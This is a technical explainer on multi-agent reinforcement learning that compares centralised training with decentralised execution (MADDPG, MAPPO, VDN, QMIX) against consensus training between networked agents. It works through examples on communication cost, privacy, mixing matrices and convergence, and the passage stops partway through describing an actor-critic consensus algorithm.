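# Parameter consensus versus centralised training in multi-agent reinforcement learning: communication, privacy and convergence

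## The team learning problem and the ways to train for it

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The agents may be warehouse robots, generators on a power grid or characters in a video game. When they form a team, their designers must decide where the learning happens. A single machine, called a central trainer, can collect every agent's data and train all of their decision rules. Alternatively, each agent can train on its own data and occasionally average some of its learned numbers with those of its neighbours on a communication network, a step that engineers call consensus.

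Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents*, gave an early proof that the consensus approach converges for agents whose value estimates are linear functions. They also listed scalability, communication efficiency and privacy among its advantages. Whether the approach has these advantages depends a good deal on what the agents can observe and what they average.

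### A single learner

A robot is in a corridor of three cells, with an apple in the last one. The state is a complete description of the situation, which here is the robot's cell. The robot's actions are "left" and "right". After each action the environment returns a number called the reward, which is 1 for reaching the apple and 0 otherwise. The robot's policy, or actor, is the rule it uses to pick an action from what it observes, for instance "in cell 1, go right with probability 0.6". In problems much larger than this one, the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's parameters.

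The step from cell 1 to cell 2 earns nothing, yet it is a good step. A critic, which is a learned estimate of future reward, lets the robot recognise this. Suppose the critic currently predicts 0.4 from cell 1 and 0.8 from cell 2, and that each step of delay shrinks a reward to 0.9 of its value (the discount factor, γ). The robot moves right and receives 0. The gap between the old prediction and what the robot now has reason to expect is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

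δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s) = 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.32

Here V is the critic's prediction, s the old state and s′ the new one. The error is positive, so the move went better than predicted. With a learning rate of 0.1, the prediction for cell 1 rises from 0.4 to 0.432, and "right" becomes more likely there. Methods that train a policy and a critic together are called actor-critic methods. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes them as combining two older families, one that learns only values and one that adjusts the policy directly.

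Some papers replace discounting with the long-run average reward per step. The TD error then becomes δ = r − μ + V(s′) − V(s), where μ is a running estimate of that average. Zhang and colleagues (2018) use this version.

### Several learners and one goal

Now put N agents in the environment. They act simultaneously, and their combined choice, the joint action, influences both the next state and every agent's reward. In the 2018 formulation each agent has its own reward function and observes only its own rewards, while the team wants to maximise

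J = the long-run average of (r¹ + r² + … + rᴺ) / N

where rⁱ is the reward of agent i. Amato (2024), in *A First Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines cooperation more narrowly: all agents receive one common reward. That is a special case of the average, as Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out. The difference matters for communication. With a common reward, every agent already holds the number that the team wants to raise. With local rewards no agent holds it, and some information has to travel.

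The stag hunt, an example in the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024), shows how two learners can end up with less than they could both get. Two hunters each choose stag or hare. They get 4 each if both choose stag and 2 each if both choose hare. If only one chooses stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 3. Early in learning, both choose more or less at random, so stag earns 2 on average and hare earns 2.5. Each hunter therefore drifts towards hare, which makes stag an even worse choice for the other.

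Suppose instead that each hunter learns from the average of the two rewards. Against a random partner, stag now earns 2.75 and hare 1.75. Stag is the better choice whenever the partner chooses it more than one sixth of the time, down from two thirds with private rewards. Below one sixth, the pair still ends up hunting hares, so sharing the reward makes the good outcome much easier to reach but doesn't guarantee it.

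### Why learning alone is unstable

In independent learning each agent trains alone and treats the others as part of the environment. The trouble is that this part of the environment keeps changing. For agent 1 in a team of two, the probability of the next state is

P¹(s′ | s, a¹) = Σ P(s′ | s, a¹, a²) π²(a² | s)

where the sum runs over the teammate's possible actions a². The true dynamics P stay fixed, but the teammate's policy π² sits inside the formula, and it shifts with every update that the teammate makes. Researchers call this non-stationarity.

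Suppose a crate moves, earning a reward of 1, only if two robots push it together. If the second robot pushes 20% of the time, the first robot's expected reward for pushing is 0.2. Once the second robot has learned to push 90% of the time, that expected reward rises to 0.9. The first robot's critic is now badly wrong and any old experience it has stored is misleading, even though the crate hasn't changed. Because both robots are adapting to each other, the values they are trying to learn can keep changing, sometimes in cycles.

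This removes the assumption behind the standard single-agent convergence proofs. Albrecht and colleagues report an analysis of an idealised independent learner in games with two agents and two actions. The learner converges in some classes of game, fails to converge in others, and converges only under certain conditions in a third group. Its behaviour can be chaotic even in the prisoner's dilemma.

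A shared reward also makes it difficult to assign credit to individual agents. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe two agents that are rewarded jointly for collecting resources. If one walks away from a resource just as the other picks one up, the reward reinforces the first agent's mistake. A critic that takes the joint action as input can, in principle, distinguish the two agents' contributions, but training it requires data on every agent's actions.

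Independent learning can still work despite these problems. In the textbook's foraging task, two agents on an 11-by-11 grid had to collect two items, one of which needed both of them. Independent learners improved sooner than a single central learner because each had 6 actions to explore in a given state, while the central learner had 36 joint actions. Both approaches eventually found the optimal 13-step solution. Independent learning often does well in larger benchmarks too, but there is no general guarantee that it will. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites attempts to improve it without a central trainer, through learning rules that run on several timescales and methods for adapting quickly when a teammate's policy suddenly changes.

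### What partial observability adds

Unlike the robot in the corridor, which could see the whole state, an agent under partial observability sees only part of it, so two situations that call for different actions may look identical. Memory helps because the agent can act on its history of observations and actions instead of the latest observation alone. But the number of possible histories grows quickly. By Amato's count, an agent with two actions and two observations has 31 possible observation histories over five steps, which allows 2³¹, or about two billion, deterministic policies. A pair of such agents has roughly 4.6 × 10¹⁸ joint policies. In the worst case, the computation needed to find the best joint policy grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem.

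Partial observability also prevents a team from decentralising by training one central policy and giving every agent a copy. This works when every agent sees the full state, because each can compute the joint action and carry out its own part. When agents see different things, none of them has the input that the central policy needs, and in general there may be no way to split that policy into individual ones.

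Much therefore depends on what a consensus method lets its agents see. In the 2018 paper, agents observe the full state and everyone's actions, and only the rewards are private. *Networked Agents in the Dark* (Varela, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) gives each agent only its own observations, actions and rewards, plus its neighbours' messages.

### Five arrangements

The ways of training differ in who knows what, and the answer can change between training and use.

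| Arrangement | In training | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Fully centralised control | One learner sees all observations, actions and rewards | A central policy sees all observations and picks every agent's action |
| Centralised training, decentralised execution (CTDE) | A central trainer sees all observations, actions and rewards, and sometimes the full state | Each agent acts on its own observations |
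| Federated learning | Each agent sees its own data; a server sees the agents' parameters and returns an average | Each agent acts on its own observations |
| Networked agents | Each agent sees its own data and its neighbours' messages; some methods also assume the full state and joint action | Each agent acts on what it observes, usually without messages |
| Independent learning | Each agent sees only its own data | Each agent acts on its own observations |

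Fully centralised control treats the team as one large agent. This removes the non-stationarity that teammates cause, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with team size. Three foragers with six actions each have 216 joint actions, and five have 7,776. Every agent must also stay connected to the central policy for as long as the system runs. Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) avoids both problems and is the most common arrangement in current research. Typically, a critic uses every agent's observations to guide training, while each policy uses only its own agent's observations, so the critic is not needed after training.

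Federated learning falls between CTDE and networked agents. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cheruiyot, Kiprotich and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that train locally and then send their parameters to a server, which averages them and returns the result for the next round. Raw experience stays with the agents, and the server does not learn from it directly, so the server is not a central trainer in the full sense. The survey also allows the agents to work in different environments, where they do not disturb one another's learning. Results from that setting do not necessarily carry over to agents that share an environment, such as robots pushing the same crate.

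Networked agents use no server and exchange messages only with their neighbours. Varela and colleagues allow these messages only between training episodes, so the trained agents act without communicating, as CTDE agents do.

The term "decentralised training" can mislead because papers use it differently. It means separate learning without any exchange in Amato's introduction, but learning with peer-to-peer exchange in the survey by Cheruiyot and colleagues. The 2019 overview by Zhang and colleagues uses "decentralised" for both.

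It also helps to separate the performance lost by acting alone from the performance lost by training without a centre. Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, measured how far decentralised agents fell short of near-optimal central solutions when maintaining a system of four deteriorating components. The average loss was 0.3% when all four components had to work and 10.3% when any one was enough, though the best algorithm lost 6.3% in the second case. Redundancy probably increases the loss because the agents have to decide, without communicating, which of them will do the repairs. CTDE agents and networked agents that act without messages both face that difficulty, so it would be a mistake to attribute the whole loss to consensus.

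### Where a central trainer is unwelcome

A central trainer is easy to arrange when the team learns in a simulator, as it often does for video games and robotics. Outside a simulator, there may be no machine suitable for central training, or none that everyone trusts.

Varela and colleagues give the example of economic dispatch, in which power producers jointly work out how much each should generate. Each producer has a cost curve, which relates its output to its costs and which competitors could exploit when bidding to buy or sell energy. The producers therefore want to cooperate on the schedule without sharing their data. A central server would be feasible, but it would have access to that data.

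In wireless sensor networks, another of their examples, devices have little processing power and limited capacity to communicate, packets get lost at random, and there may be no common server within reach. These limits are a good reason not to send all data to one place, but they don't obviously favour parameter consensus, since a device that struggles to transmit precise measurements will also struggle to transmit a neural network repeatedly.

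### Three questions

The choice between a central trainer and consensus comes down to three questions.

In centralised training, agents send their experience to a central trainer, so traffic grows with the number of steps they take. Agents that average parameters send messages as long as the parameter list, however little experience they have gathered. Which scheme sends less data before the policies reach a given quality depends on the size of the networks, the number of links and the number of communication rounds, where one round is an exchange between all pairs of neighbours.

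Privacy depends on who can learn what about whom. The observer may be a server, a neighbour or an eavesdropper, and the agent observed may be a rival producer. Zhang and colleagues based their 2018 privacy claim on the fact that no agent has to disclose its reward function or policy. This describes what the agents send, but leaves open what a neighbour could infer from critic parameters shaped by those private rewards.

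The strongest kind of convergence result in Albrecht and colleagues' list is that the joint policy itself converges to a solution. Weaker results cover only the expected reward, or the reward averaged over training. A flat learning curve establishes none of these. For consensus methods, a proof that the agents' parameters come to agree doesn't show that they agree on a good policy. In the stag hunt, for example, both hunters can settle on hare even though they would earn more by hunting stag together.

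## Setting up centralised training with decentralised execution

The term centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) covers a wide range of methods. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, notes that nobody seems to have defined the term formally, and takes it to include any information or coordination available in training but not in use. Most methods follow the same loop:

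1. The agents act for a while, each choosing from its own observations, or from its own history if it has a memory.
2. The central trainer collects all the observations, actions and rewards, and sometimes the full state of the environment.
3. The trainer compares its predictions of future reward with what actually happened and corrects them.
4. The trainer uses the corrected predictions to improve the policies, returns them to the agents, and starts again.

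The main design choice is which function makes the predictions in step 3. It can be a central critic, which evaluates the whole team's behaviour while separate policies choose the actions, or a team value function that combines one value function per agent.

### A central critic with local actors

The critic in the corridor example predicted V, the future reward from a given state. Team methods often use an action-value, Q(h, a), instead. This is the reward to expect if the agents, with joint history h, take the joint action a now and follow their current policies afterwards. The trainer then adjusts the parameters θᵢ of agent i's policy along the gradient

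∇J(θᵢ) = E[ Q(h, a) ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) ]

where E is an average over the team's experience. The log term is the direction in which to move the parameters to make action aᵢ more likely, and Q determines how hard to push. The policy πᵢ takes only the agent's own history hᵢ as input, which is why the agent can later act alone. In practice the trainer usually subtracts V(h) from Q(h, a). The difference, called the advantage, measures how much better the joint action was than the team's average behaviour, and the TD error is a common estimate of it.

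In the example of the crate that takes two robots to move, a local critic's value for pushing changed whenever the second robot's policy did. A central critic scores the two robots' actions together, so pushing together is worth 1 and pushing alone is worth 0, regardless of the second robot's policy.

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu et al., 2017) introduced MADDPG, a method in which the critic receives the actions of all agents. Given these actions, the dynamics the critic has to learn stay the same when teammates' policies change. This helps only partly in longer tasks, because future rewards depend on what the teammates do later.

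MADDPG suits continuous actions, such as how hard to push. Each agent has a deterministic policy μᵢ, which maps an observation oᵢ to one action, and a central critic Qᵢ of its own, so the agents may have different rewards. The gradient is

∇J(θᵢ) = E[ ∇_θᵢ μᵢ(oᵢ) · ∇_aᵢ Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N) ], evaluated at aᵢ = μᵢ(oᵢ)

Here x contains all the agents' observations and possibly more of the state. The term on the right measures how the predicted reward would change if agent i pushed slightly harder, and the term on the left shows which parameter changes would make it do so. The trainer fits the critic to the target

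y = rᵢ + γQᵢ′(x′, a₁′, …, a_N′)

where Qᵢ′ is a slowly updated copy of the critic and the next actions a′ come from similar copies of all the policies. The trainer therefore needs everyone's policies as well as everyone's data. Lowe and colleagues regard this as a mild requirement in simulation. They also tested a version in which agents estimated their teammates' policies, and it succeeded just as often. But those estimates come from the teammates' observations and actions, so this version doesn't keep the data private.

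In one test, Lowe and colleagues paired a speaker, which knew which of three landmarks was the goal, with a listener, which could move but didn't know the goal. The listener reached the goal in 84.0% of trials with MADDPG and 32.0% when the two agents trained independently with the single-agent version of the algorithm. They suggest that independent learners get inconsistent signals, since a speaker that sends the right message is still penalised when the listener goes the wrong way.

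MAPPO, which Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, tested on four families of games, adapts a single-agent method called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Its critic predicts V from global information and does not take the actions as input. For each recorded action, the trainer computes the ratio ρ of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and maximises the average of

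min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A )

where A is the advantage and clip keeps ρ between the two limits. A small bonus for randomness encourages exploration. Suppose A is 0.5 and ε is 0.2. An action that has become 1.3 times as likely then scores 0.6 instead of 0.65, and making it still more likely gains nothing.

This limit on policy changes is useful in a team because each agent's policy is part of the other agents' environment. Yu and colleagues found that training too many times on the same batch of data hurt performance, and they suspect non-stationarity is the cause. They recommend at most 10 passes over each batch on difficult tasks, a clipping parameter ε below 0.2, and rescaling the critic's targets as typical rewards change.

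MADDPG can keep learning from stored experience, whereas MAPPO needs a fresh batch after each round of updates. If the agents and the trainer are on different machines, MAPPO's agents have to wait for new policies before they collect more data. Even so, some form of MAPPO is still the most widely used central-critic method, according to Amato.

### Splitting the team's value between agents

Value-based methods have no separate policy; the agent takes the action with the highest predicted value. This is hard to apply directly to a team, because five foragers with six actions each would have to compare 7,776 joint actions, and none of them has all the observations needed to do so.

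Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, made the problem manageable by writing the team's value as a sum:

Q_tot(h, a) = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Q_N(h_N, a_N)

A sum is largest when each of its terms is largest, so every agent can pick its own best action and the team still gets the best joint action according to Q_tot. The five foragers now compare 30 values between them. The method is known as VDN, and its trainer adjusts all the networks together to reduce the squared error

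( r + γ Σ max Qᵢ(hᵢ′, aᵢ′) − Σ Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) )²

where each maximum is over agent i's own next actions. Only the team reward r enters this formula, and training works out how to divide the credit. The individual Qᵢ are not forecasts of what each agent will earn. Adding 5 to one and subtracting 5 from another leaves the total unchanged.

The sum is also VDN's main limitation. The table gives the rewards for the crate, with VDN's closest fit in brackets. The fit minimises the squared error when all four combinations are equally common in the data.

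| | Second robot pushes | Second robot waits |
|---|---|---|
| First robot pushes | 1 (0.75) | 0 (0.25) |
| First robot waits | 0 (0.25) | 0 (−0.25) |

If the joint value is the sum of Q₁ and Q₂, the first robot's gain from pushing must be the same whether or not the second robot pushes. In the true reward table, that gain is 1 if the second robot pushes and 0 otherwise, so no choice of Q₁ and Q₂ can reproduce the rewards. The robots still act correctly here, because pushing together has the highest fitted value.

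Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a more flexible method, QMIX. It replaces the sum with a mixing network f whose output never falls when one of its inputs rises:

Q_tot = f(Q₁, …, Q_N; s), with ∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

This condition is enough for the agents to choose their actions separately. When an agent switches to the action with its highest Qᵢ, the team's predicted value, Q_tot, cannot fall, so the agents' individual best actions together maximise it. QMIX enforces the condition by keeping the mixing network's weights non-negative. Additional networks set those weights from the full state s, so the agents' values can combine differently in different situations. The mixing network and the full state are not needed after training.

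A monotonic mixing function can represent the crate example exactly. If each robot's value is 1 for pushing and 0 for waiting, then max(0, Q₁ + Q₂ − 1) is 1 when both push and 0 otherwise.

QMIX cannot represent the rewards of the stag hunt either. If the hunters share the average reward, each gets 4 when both choose stag, 2 when both choose hare, and 1.5 when they choose differently, so each does best by matching the other's choice. Monotonic mixing rules this out because it requires each hunter to rank its actions in the same order whatever the other does.

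What the agents then learn depends on which actions they try. If both hunters choose stag half the time, VDN's closest fit still gives two stags the highest value, 3.25. If they choose stag only 10% of the time, the fit is 1.57 for two stags and 1.97 for two hares, so the hunters choose hare and get 2 instead of 4. The tipping point is choosing stag one sixth of the time, the same as for two separate learners with a shared reward.

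Value decomposition can miss the best solution to a maintenance problem when the system has redundant components, as Bhustali and colleagues showed with a one-step repair game. In such a system, the benefit of one agent's repair depends on whether a teammate is making a repair at the same time.

Later methods loosen the restriction. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) trains an unrestricted central value function alongside the monotonic one, and gives more weight to joint actions that look promising when fitting the monotonic function. QPLEX (2021) can represent any team value function whose best joint action consists of the agents' individual best actions, including the stag hunt table. But the hunters may still not try stag together often enough for QPLEX to learn the table. In his 2026 survey, Amato ranks QPLEX among the best-performing CTDE methods, while VDN serves mostly as a baseline.

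QMIX is still a common point of comparison. Yu and colleagues found that MAPPO did at least as well as QMIX on most maps of a StarCraft II benchmark when both had the same amount of experience. In a simulated football exercise with three attackers, MAPPO scored in 88.0% of attempts and QMIX in 8.1%.

### What the trainer must see

All four methods use pooled data, but they don't all need the same things.

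| Method | Data from the agents | Also needed in training |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | Each agent's observations, actions and rewards | Copies of all the policies; extra state information is optional |
| MAPPO | Each agent's observations and actions, and the team reward | Global information for the critic, and the probability that the old policy gave to each action |
| VDN | Each agent's observations and actions, and the team reward | All the agents' value networks |
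| QMIX | Each agent's observations and actions, and the team reward | All the agents' value networks, and the full state |

These requirements apply when everything runs in one place, but the equations would allow some methods to work with much less communication. In VDN, each agent could keep its own network and history. At each step, it would send the trainer two numbers: its value for the action it took and its highest value for the next step. The trainer would add the values, compute the team's TD error, and return that one number to every agent. To learn from old experience, the agents would only have to replay the same episodes in step.

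QMIX could work in much the same way, with a separately scaled error for each agent, but the trainer would still need the full state. MAPPO's trainer could return advantages and let the agents update their own policies, but its critic would still need global information, which in many applications means every agent's observations. Keeping data private is therefore harder with a central critic than with a sum of local values, although even two numbers per step could reveal something about an agent's situation.

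### Sharing one network

Many CTDE systems also give all the agents the same network, which is called parameter sharing. With ten identical robots, for example, a single policy learns from the experience of all ten. The robots can still behave differently because they observe different things, and designers often add an identity number to each agent's input so that the robots can take on different roles.

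Yu and colleagues shared policy and critic parameters wherever the agents had the same kinds of observations and actions, and found this made learning more efficient. Sharing parameters is less suitable when the agents differ. Llanes, Jensen and Coogan (2026), in *Merging model-based control with multi-agent reinforcement learning...*, trained a drone to land on a moving rover and gave each machine its own policy.

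Independent PPO (IPPO) is the version of PPO in which each critic uses only local observations. When the agents share one network, updating it requires collecting all their data, so Amato classifies shared-parameter IPPO as a form of CTDE despite the "independent" in its name.

### Training in a simulator and training in the field

Rashid and colleagues motivate CTDE by noting that teams can often train in a simulator or laboratory, where the hidden state is available and communication is unlimited. Yu and colleagues ran their experiments on a single desktop computer with one graphics card. In such a setup, the agents are parts of one program, and sending an observation to the trainer means copying it within memory. The data also have a single owner, so sharing them with the trainer raises no privacy concern.

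When a central trainer has unrestricted access to everything, the usual arguments for consensus are weak, because there is no network traffic to save and no privacy to protect. Parameter averaging might still help if it learned faster or coped better with very large teams, but showing this would require comparing it with that trainer.

A team can train centrally even if its policies will later run in the field without central control. Llanes and colleagues gave the critic the full state during training, while the policies used only local observations, and then tested the policies on a real drone and rover. Every landing succeeded when the policies included a controller based on a physical model of the machines, compared with 60% for ordinary neural networks. Both versions trained with MAPPO, so the choice of controller probably mattered more here than where the training took place.

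The comparison with consensus matters when training uses data from separate devices or owners. This may be necessary because a simulator is too inaccurate or because conditions change after deployment. Every observation the critic needs must then cross a real network, and new policies must be sent back. Rival power producers could keep some of their operating data from the trainer by using a shared simulator, but only if they were willing to put accurate models of their own costs into it.

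### When a central critic helps

Giving a central critic access to everything can make it harder to train, so it may not do better than a local one. Lowe and colleagues acknowledge that the input to MADDPG's critic grows with the number of agents. If each observation contains 100 numbers, the combined observations give the critic 500 inputs for five agents and 2,700 for 27. The input grows even faster if each observation describes every teammate.

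Yu and colleagues found that joining all the agents' observations worked badly in StarCraft, particularly with many agents. A summary of the game state also did poorly on harder maps, probably because it left out details specific to each agent. Combining the summary with the agent's own observation worked best, and removing duplicated information sometimes helped further.

A critic that receives only the true state can also produce misleading values. Amato illustrates this with a standard problem in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and the agents can listen for it before opening one. Listening reduces the agents' uncertainty, but a critic that receives the tiger's location assigns the same value before and after they listen, so they never learn that listening is worthwhile. Giving the critic the agents' histories as well as the state fixes this. State-only critics can still do well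 in benchmarks such as StarCraft, where the agents can observe nearly everything that matters.

Even a well-designed central critic may not produce better policies than a local one. Suppose two robots earn a reward of 1 only if both push a crate, and the second robot pushes 20% of the time. When the first robot pushes, the central critic gives it a score of 1 if the second also pushes and 0 otherwise, while an accurate local critic gives it 0.2 every time. The central critic's scores also average 0.2, so both critics move the policy in the same direction on average, but the central critic's signal is noisier.

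Amato cites work by Lyu and colleagues showing that this equivalence holds more generally under mild assumptions. In their experiments, central critics often performed about as well as local ones and sometimes worse. But the theory assumes that both critics are accurate. If the second robot starts pushing 90% of the time, the local critic's 0.2 is out of date, while the central critic's scores for each pair of actions remain correct. A central critic tends to have less bias but more noise, so the better choice depends on whether bias or noise causes more trouble in a given task.

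Yu and colleagues found that MAPPO, which uses a central critic, and IPPO, which uses a local one, performed similarly on most StarCraft maps, but each did better on some. On a map with 27 friendly units, agents trained with the better of two central critics won 93.8% of games, compared with 69.5% for the local critic. On another map, agents trained with one of the central critics won 63.3%, compared with 82.8% for the local critic, though results there varied a lot between runs.

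The advantage was clearer in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. MAPPO's critic received the missing cards as input. With two players, the average scores were almost the same, at 23.89 for MAPPO and 24.00 for IPPO. With five players, MAPPO averaged 23.04 and IPPO 20.75. This suggests that a central critic is most useful when each agent lacks important information and has several teammates to coordinate with.

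These comparisons are weaker evidence of the value of central training as a whole. In StarCraft, all the agents shared their networks, so IPPO also learned from every agent's experience, even though its critic took only local observations as input. The similar scores therefore show that joint observations added little to the critic, but not how much the team gained from pooling its experience. Agents that train separately lose that pooling and need another way to learn from one another.

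## Setting up training by consensus between neighbours

Agents without a central trainer can pool what they learn by averaging numbers with their neighbours. Each communication round carries information one link further, so no agent has to hear from the whole team directly. The speed of this process depends on the network, which is easiest to see with plain averaging, without learning.

### Averaging around a ring

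Four agents form a ring, each linked to the agent on either side. Agent 1 holds the number 8 and the others hold 0. In every round, each agent replaces its number with the average of its own and its two neighbours' numbers, each weighted by one third.

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 0 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
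| 2 | 2.67 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 2.07 | 2.07 | 1.78 | 2.07 | 0.30 |

The total stays at 8 and the disagreement shrinks by exactly a factor of three per round, so all four numbers approach the true average of 2.

That factor depends on the network and the weights. Averaging changes some patterns of numbers only by multiplying them by a fixed factor, called an eigenvalue. The pattern in which everyone agrees has an eigenvalue of 1, since averaging leaves it unchanged. On the ring of four, every other such pattern has an eigenvalue of 1/3 or −1/3, so each round of averaging cuts any disagreement to a third of its size. The minus sign means that highs and lows also swap places. The spectral gap is one minus the size of the second-largest eigenvalue, which is 2/3 here.

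Longer rings are much slower. With the same weights, the second-largest eigenvalue on a ring of n agents, for n of at least 4, is

λ₂ = 1/3 + (2/3) cos(360°/n)

For a ring of twenty agents, the second-largest eigenvalue of the averaging matrix is about 0.967, which leaves a spectral gap of only 0.033. Cutting the disagreement a hundredfold can then take 139 rounds, compared with 5 on a ring of four. A ring of forty can need 559. Disagreement shrinks most slowly when half the ring has high values and the other half low ones, because almost every agent then has neighbours that nearly agree with it, so averaging changes little.

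The shape of the network matters as much as its size. *Network Topology and Communication-Computation Tradeoffs in Decentralized Optimization* (Nedić, Olshevsky and Rabbat, 2017) compares how the number of rounds grows with the number of agents, n, using a cautious version of the Metropolis weights described below. The number of rounds grows roughly with n² on a line of agents, and only slightly faster than n on a square grid. It doesn't grow with n on expander graphs, which have few links but no bottlenecks. A designer who can choose the links may therefore gain more from a few long-distance ones than from many extra rounds.

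### The mixing matrix

The weights for one round form a table called the mixing matrix, W. If agent i puts weight wᵢⱼ on agent j's number, the update is

xᵢ ← Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ

where wᵢⱼ is 0 for agents without a link. Chen, Michelusi and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Consensus, Optimization, and Learning under Communication Constraints*, give three conditions under which a fixed matrix always leads to the true average. Each row must sum to one, so that agents that already agree stay in agreement. Each column must also sum to one, so that the total doesn't change. And every eigenvalue except the first must be smaller than 1 in size, so that disagreement dies out.

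Designers can easily break the column condition by accident. Suppose agents A, B and C stand in a line, and each takes the plain average of its own number and its neighbours' numbers. The end agents use weights of one half and B uses weights of one third. If B starts with 9 and the others with 0, the team settles on 3.86 instead of the true average of 3, because B's number gets a weight of three sevenths. In a team of learners, B's reward would count for three sevenths of the objective because B has more neighbours.

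Metropolis weights avoid this. Each link between agents i and j gets the weight

wᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + max(dᵢ, dⱼ))

where d is an agent's number of neighbours, and each agent puts whatever weight remains on its own number. For the three agents in a line, this gives:

| | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Agent B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Agent C | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

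Every row and column of the weight matrix now sums to one. Neighbours only have to tell each other how many links they have, so no agent needs to know the whole network. Averaging can be slow when some agents have far more neighbours than others, because every link to a hub with many neighbours gets a tiny weight. Nedić and colleagues note that averaging on a star network can be as slow as on a line. An engineer who knows the whole network can compute weights that make averaging faster.

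The weight an agent gives its own number also matters. If each of the four agents in the ring gives a weight of one half to each neighbour and zero to itself, 8, 0, 0, 0 becomes 0, 4, 0, 4, then 4, 0, 4, 0, and the numbers keep alternating between those last two sets.

### When links come and go

Robots move out of radio range and packets get lost, so the mixing matrix may differ from round to round. The network need not be connected in any single round. Nedić and colleagues explain that it is enough for the combined links from each block of consecutive rounds to connect all the agents, provided that the weights are not vanishingly small and every agent keeps some weight on its own number.

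Intermittent links can even help. Suppose only the pairs 1–2 and 3–4 can communicate in odd rounds, and only 2–3 and 4–1 in even rounds. The Metropolis weights are then one half, so starting values of 8, 0, 0, 0 become 4, 4, 0, 0 after the first round and reach the exact average, 2, 2, 2, 2, after the second, although the network is not connected in either round.

One-way losses cause more trouble. If agent 2's message reaches agent 1 but the reply gets lost, agent 1 drops to 4 while agent 2 stays at 0. Half the total has disappeared, and later averaging can't restore it. The 2018 method by Zhang and colleagues tolerates some one-way loss. The rows of its weight matrix must always sum to one, but the columns need to do so only on average over the random links. Losses that are equally likely in both directions meet this condition, as long as they don't depend on the rewards. If messages from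 one agent get lost more often than messages to it, that agent's reward will count for too little.

### From averaging to learning

Distributed optimisation combines averaging with a local improvement step. Each agent has a private function fᵢ, and the team looks for the x that minimises the average of these functions. In decentralised gradient descent, each agent averages with its neighbours and also moves a little downhill on its own function:

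xᵢ ← Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ − (step size) × ∇fᵢ(xᵢ)

Researchers have studied consensus schemes since the 1980s. *QD-Learning* (Kar, Moura and Poor, 2012) brought the idea to reinforcement learning with a distributed form of Q-learning, which learns action-values in a table. Each agent corrects its table using its own costs and moves each entry towards its neighbours' entries. The weight on agreement shrinks more slowly than the weight on new data, so agreement eventually dominates. A remote controller chooses the actions, and the agents are more like sensors, such as thermometers around a building. The table also needs an entry for every state-action pair.

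An earlier actor-critic method let agents act for themselves. According to *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Pennesi and Paschalidis proposed it in 2010 for agents whose actions don't affect one another's state transitions. That condition excludes robots pushing the same crate, for example.

### Why each agent needs the team's value

Zhang and colleagues addressed the case in which agents choose their own actions and share an environment. They started with a theorem that gives each agent's policy gradient in the same form as with a central critic. The team's action-value Q(s, a) here counts future reward, averaged over the agents, in excess of the long-run average J. For agent i with policy parameters θⁱ,

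∇J(θⁱ) = E[ Q(s, a) ∇ log πⁱ(aⁱ | s) ] = E[ Aⁱ(s, a) ∇ log πⁱ(aⁱ | s) ]

where the local advantage is

Aⁱ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ πⁱ(b | s) Q(s, b, a⁻ⁱ)

The sum runs over the actions b that agent i could have taken, and a⁻ⁱ stands for the teammates' actions, which stay fixed.

The proof has two main steps. First, the agents choose their actions independently given the state, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum in which only one term contains θⁱ, which gives the formula with Q. Second, subtracting something that doesn't depend on agent i's own action makes no difference on average, because the agent's action probabilities always sum to one and raising some therefore lowers others by the same amount. This means Aⁱ, which is usually less noisy, can replace Q.

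Suppose two robots must push a crate together to move it. If the second robot pushes and the first pushes half the time, the first robot's local advantage for pushing is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the second robot waits, the advantage is 0, because the first robot could not have moved the crate alone.

Each agent can compute the log term alone because it involves only the agent's own policy, but the Q in the formula is the team's. If an action in a team of two earns its agent 1 and reduces the teammate's reward by 3, a critic trained on the agent's own reward scores the action at +1, although it lowers the team's average by 1. An agent that followed this critic would learn to favour actions that harm the team. With a central trainer, a shared critic supplies the team's value. Networked agents have to estimate that value together, because no single agent sees all the rewards.

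### The action-value algorithm

In the first of the paper's two algorithms, each agent i keeps a critic Q(s, a; ωⁱ) with parameters ωⁱ, and a running average μⁱ of its own reward. After the team takes joint action a in state s, every agent goes through these steps:

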